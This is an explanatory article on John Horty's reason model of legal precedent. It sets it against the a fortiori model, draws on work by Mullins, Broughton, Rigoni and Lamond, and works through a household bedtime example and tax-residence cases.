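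The definitions do not specify which facts may count as factors, so they cannot rule out a silly distinction that a court is willing to stand by. Mullins reports that Horty at first suggested extra limits on which rationales courts could acceptably give, to separate the reason model from the a fortiori model, but later revised that view. Any remaining limits are informal. Lawyers share a sense of which differences matter, and a judge who ignores it can expect criticism from colleagues and reversal on appeal. How tightly precedent binds in practice therefore depends partly on legal culture, which can vary between countries and courts.

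## Do a court's stated reasons bind? Critics and reviews

Under the reason model, how far a decision binds depends on the reason the court gave for it. The a fortiori model leaves the court's reason out. Later courts compare only facts and outcomes, and they must follow a precedent only when two conditions hold:

1. The new case has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent.
2. The new case has no factor favouring the loser that the precedent lacked.

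The reason model keeps the second condition but relaxes the first, so the new case needs only the factors in the court's stated reason.

Suppose Emma's first case is still the household's only precedent, and a week later she asks Jack if she can stay up. As before, she has done her homework and left some of her dinner, but this time she has skipped her chores, so the facts are {A, D}. On the reason model, Jack must say yes, because Jo ranked age above an unfinished dinner and did not mention chores. On the a fortiori model, he may say no, because Emma's case is weaker than it was last week.

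The difference can be large. Suppose five factors favoured the winner of a precedent, the court cited one, and each factor appears independently in half of later cases. Half of later cases will then contain the cited factor, but only one in thirty-two will contain all five.

Horty proved that the a fortiori model is a special case of the reason model. The two models require the same decisions if the past cases are consistent and every court cites all the factors that favour the winner. The a fortiori model can therefore be read charitably as assuming that each court implicitly relied on all of those factors, whatever reasons it stated. In 1930 the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart similarly argued that a case's ratio comes from its outcome and the facts the court treated as material, and he gave little weight to how the judge had worded the reasons.

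Most legal theorists disagree with Goodhart about this, and the reason model is meant to reflect their view. But several plausible changes to the model remove the extra constraint.

### Counting what is missing

The set {A, D} represents Emma's undone chores only by omitting a factor. Jack could reasonably say that undone chores count against her. If so, they need their own factor, N, and her situation becomes {A, D, N}. Jo never weighed N, because Emma had done her chores on the night Jo decided. Jack may therefore refuse on the basis of {N}, and he is exactly as free as he would be on the a fortiori model.

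The household already treats homework this way. Undone homework counts against a child, but finished homework is not a factor. Finished chores, however, count in a child's favor, while undone chores are not a factor, and nothing in the story explains the difference. So whether Jo's stated reason binds Jack can depend on how someone chose to write down the facts.

Broughton (2025), in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*, showed that the two models can be made to coincide even when cases contain only simple factors. They coincide if the absence of any factor for one side counts as a factor for the other. Whenever a new case lacks a factor that helped the winner of the precedent, the loser's side then gains a factor that the earlier court never weighed, and the later court can use it to distinguish the precedent. The precedent therefore binds only if the new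 case has every factor that helped the winner, which is the first condition of the a fortiori model.

Courts sometimes treat a fact and its absence as favouring opposite sides. Broughton cites two US Supreme Court decisions on racial discrimination. A discriminatory purpose behind a city's redrawn boundaries counted for the people challenging them in *Gomillion v Lightfoot* (1960), while the lack of such a purpose counted for the government in *Washington v Davis* (1976).

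But some factors have no opposite. If a company bribed its rival's employee to get a trade secret, that favours the rival, but Mullins points out that the absence of a bribe doesn't favour the company, since not bribing anyone is merely normal. This can seem paradoxical, because bad news for one side of a lawsuit ought to be good news for the other. Broughton suggests separating a side's chance of winning from the reasons in its favour. Learning that there was no bribe makes the company more likely to win, but doesn't give the court a reason to decide in the company's favour.

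The court's stated reason therefore still matters for factors like bribery. Suppose a court ruled for a plaintiff because she had taken security measures, and the case also involved a bribe. If the next case is the same except that there was no bribe, the reason model requires a decision for the plaintiff, but the a fortiori model does not.

Counting absences also requires later readers to interpret a court's silence. If a report doesn't mention chores, they have to guess whether the child did them. Sometimes this is easy. When a court gives a remedy for a misleading statement in a contract without saying whether the plaintiff relied on it, later courts can assume that she did, since the court would almost certainly have said so if it had found otherwise. In other cases, the court may not mention a factor only because nobody raised it. Mullins therefore doubts that one can safely treat every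 unmentioned factor as absent.

### Facts that come in degrees

In Chapter 7, Horty extends the model to facts that come in degrees, which he calls dimensions. In a dispute over whether someone who moved abroad has changed her tax residence, the dimensions are the number of months she has spent abroad and the share of her income she earned there. More of either favours a change.

Horty turns dimensions into reasons by setting thresholds. "A stay of at least 12 months" is a reason for finding a change, and "a stay of at most 24 months" is a reason against. Both can apply to the same person.

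Suppose a woman spent 36 months abroad and earned 70% of her income there. A court found that she had changed her residence, because she had stayed at least 12 months. The next case concerns a man who spent 24 months abroad and earned 80% of his income there. He also stayed at least 12 months, and he earned a larger share of his income abroad than she did, so the precedent seems to settle his case.

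Under Horty's original definitions, the 12-month threshold set in the woman's case makes no difference to the outcome of the man's. Her case ranks "at least 12 months" above every opposing reason that was true of her. "At most 40 months" was true of her, but "at most 24 months" was not, so no court has weighed it. The later court may therefore rely on it to find that the man has not changed his residence. If he had stayed 35 months, the court could have relied on "at most 35 months" in the same way.

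Horty proved in *Reasoning with Dimensions and Magnitudes* (2019) that this always happens. With dimensions, the reason model requires a decision only when the a fortiori model also requires it. Suppose the a fortiori model leaves a court free to decide against a change. Then each precedent that found a change was stronger than the new case on at least one dimension. The court can pick one such dimension for each precedent and combine the new case's values on them, as thresholds, into a single reason. That reason did not fully hold in any of the precedents, so none of them ranks another reason above it.

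The same method works on the household example if its factors are rewritten as two dimensions, the set of points in a child's favour and the set against. Jack could then refuse Emma because her age is the only point in her favour. He can't give this reason in the original model, where a factor in a child's favour, however weak, can never be a reason for refusing.

### Attempts to keep the models apart

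One of two repairs Horty tried in the 2019 paper is a separation requirement. When a precedent's reason applies to a new case, a court that wants to decide the other way must rely on different dimensions. The man stayed at least 12 months, so the court cannot use the length of his stay as a reason to decide against him. The table shows how this changes what the woman's case requires.

| New case | New ground for deciding against a change | Must the court find a change, as first defined? | With the separation requirement? |
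|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months, 75% | None | Yes | Yes |
| 35 months, 70% | Stay of at most 35 months | No | Yes |
| 24 months, 80% | Stay of at most 24 months | No | Yes |
| 40 months, 60% | Share of at most 60% | No | No |

These results fit what the earlier court said, but separation has a drawback. If that court had cited both the length of the stay and the share of income, a later court would have no other dimension to rely on, so it could not distinguish any case that met both thresholds. In this small example, the reason would work like a rule in the serious rule model.

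The other repair limits courts to acceptable reasons, for example those with thresholds at salient values. Suppose the only salient lengths of stay are 12 and 60 months. Then the court can't cite "at most 24 months" against the man. "At most 12 months" is false of him, and "at most 60 months" was also true of the woman, so that reason was already outweighed in her case. It is hard to say which values are salient, and Horty left open what counts as an acceptable reason.

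In *Modifying the reason model* (2020), Horty instead changed the priority ordering itself. A decision now also ranks the court's reason above some opposing reasons that were not true in the earlier case. A court that held 12 months to be enough has in effect ranked that reason above "at most 24 months" too, although the woman had stayed longer than 24 months. This seems closer to what a court means when it sets a threshold well below the facts before it. The book also concludes that the priority ordering must be refined once facts come in degrees.

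Rigoni had suggested a different solution in 2018, giving some dimensions a switching point. If stays of more than 18 months favour a change and shorter ones count against it, then 24 months is a weaker reason for a change than 36, but still a reason for one. This works when everyone agrees where the switching point lies. But often nobody can say in general whether a two-year stay favours a change, only that it favours one more than a shorter stay would.

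Broughton explains why the collapse happens and why Horty's repairs work. The reason model is stricter than the a fortiori model only if a case can get weaker for one side without giving the other side a new reason, as happened with Emma's skipped chores in the original encoding. When every absence is a factor, or every lower value is a new threshold to cite, anything that weakens one side's case gives the other side a new reason. Horty's repairs all make it possible again to weaken one side's case without giving the other side a reason it may rely on.

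This makes the collapse seem to result more from letting courts count too many things as reasons than from a flaw in the idea of ranking reasons. But it also means the reason model alone cannot establish that stated reasons bind, because someone first has to decide which differences count as reasons for the other side, and lawyers may disagree about that.

### Rereading what a court said

Jack could also keep the list of factors and reread Jo's decision. He might say that Emma had done her chores that night, so Jo really decided that a nine-year-old who has done her chores can stay up. On this reading Jo's reason was {A, C}, so Jack may refuse Emma now that she has skipped her chores.

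Courts do this too. The English doctrine of common employment prevented workers from suing their employer when a fellow worker injured them. Before Parliament abolished the doctrine, the House of Lords avoided it by rereading earlier cases as limited to workers engaged in the same activity. In the extreme form, which lawyers call confining a case to its facts, a court treats a precedent as if it had depended on everything that favoured the winner.

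Mullins added restrictive reinterpretation to the reason model. A court may add factors to a precedent's reason if they were present in the case, but it may not change the outcome. Jack can add Emma's chores, for example, but not a visit from her grandmother, who wasn't there. Within these limits, reinterpretation never makes consistent precedents conflict, and it never frees a court from a decision that the a fortiori model requires. But if courts may read every precedent as narrowly as possible, the reason model requires nothing more than the a fortiori model does.

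One could try to avoid this result by treating rereading as ordinary distinguishing, with undone chores as a new factor against Emma. Mullins does not accept this as a general solution, partly because some absences favour neither side and partly because courts sometimes openly say they are interpreting the earlier decision. Broughton's result is another reason for caution, since treating every absence as a factor would cause the same collapse.

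Horty can resist the collapse because he counts restrictive reinterpretation as overruling. If only courts with the power to overrule may do it, other courts have to accept a precedent's reason as stated, and the two models remain distinct. Mullins agrees that it is a kind of overruling but calls it constrained, because part of the precedent survives. If Jack overruled Jo's decision completely, he could send a nine-year-old who had done her chores to bed because she left some dinner, but if he only reinterprets the decision, he still has to let her stay up.

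Mullins also thinks it is not enough to call the practice overruling, since some appellate courts plainly do it. He would generally allow it only in courts that have the power to overrule. The common employment example is awkward for this proposal because the House of Lords reread those cases in 1939, when it considered itself unable to overrule its own past decisions. Either it was overruling them without admitting it, or English law allowed a court to narrow a precedent that it had no power to reject.

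### How later cases protect a reason

Other cases can make a precedent harder to reread. Suppose Jo had also let Emma stay up on a night when her grandmother was visiting, though Emma had left some dinner and skipped her chores. Jo again cited only Emma's age. Jack could still avoid being bound by either decision if he reread the earlier one as resting on age and chores and the later one on age and the visit. Tonight Emma hasn't done her chores and no one is visiting, so he could refuse her. But it would look opportunistic to attribute two different reasons to Jo when she had given the same one twice.

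To capture this, Mullins treats two cases as related if they rest on the same reason and share at least one opposing factor. A court that rereads one must then reread all its related cases in the same way. Jack can't do that here, because Emma had skipped her chores on the night of the visit, so Jo's decision that night can't have depended on the chores being done. The more varied the cases in which courts apply a reason, the fewer ways later courts have to narrow it.

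Mullins offers this definition of related cases mainly as an illustration, and he is inclined to treat the limit as informal. A court that reread one case and not the other would still respect both outcomes on their facts, but it would struggle to justify the difference. If he is right, a court's stated reason may not bind strictly when later courts have the power to reread it, but a court that wants to avoid it must still offer another reading. On the a fortiori model there would be nothing to reread, and Jack could simply point out that Emma had skipped her chores.

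### Whose wording counts?

Lamond, whose proposal Horty built on, puts less weight on a court's wording than Horty does. In a 2022 essay that Mullins quotes, he says courts rarely state their ratio expressly. Even when they do, later courts are bound by "the substance of the decision, not the formulation of the ruling". Later courts usually construct the ratio from the decision. Lamond also thinks that for most purposes it doesn't matter whether we say a court distinguished a precedent or reinterpreted it.

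This challenges Horty's definitions, which take the reason for each decision as given. If later courts work out that reason for themselves, they partly determine what constrains them. The constraint can still be real, since a long line of cases can settle a reading that no single judge could easily reject. But it may be loose when a precedent is new and no court has applied it yet.

Sometimes the wording is unclear. Jo might have said, "You're nine now, and you've been good about your chores." Jack could reasonably take her reason to be {A} or {A, C}. Rigoni (2025), in *Toward Representing Interpretation in Factor-Based Models of Precedent*, sketched a version of the reason model in which a precedent can have several reasonable interpretations. According to Mullins, this allows for what the American legal scholar Richard Re calls narrowing, in which a court interprets a precedent more narrowly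 than its best reading. Re thinks narrowing is legitimate only if the precedent is ambiguous, and that otherwise it amounts to partial overruling and needs a special justification.

Under Re's condition, Jack could choose the narrower reading of Jo's remark about the chores, but he could not rewrite a clear ruling about age. Mullins accepts that in practice it is often hard to tell an ambiguous precedent from a clear one that a court would like to avoid following.

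### Responses to the book

Mullins's article engages closely with the book, though it is not a review. He praises the reason model for showing formally how precedent can bind courts and still let them develop the law according to their own values, and he finds its account of distinguishing insightful and principled. His main objection is that Horty treats restrictive reinterpretation as simply overruling, and that this does not adequately describe what appellate courts do.

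Cambridge University Press quotes Mark Schroeder, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, on its page for Horty (2025). He calls the book "both clever and insightful", praises its grasp of legal theory, logic and artificial intelligence, and recommends it to anyone interested in legal reasoning. The publisher lists his statement under "Reviews", but it is an endorsement and raises no objections.
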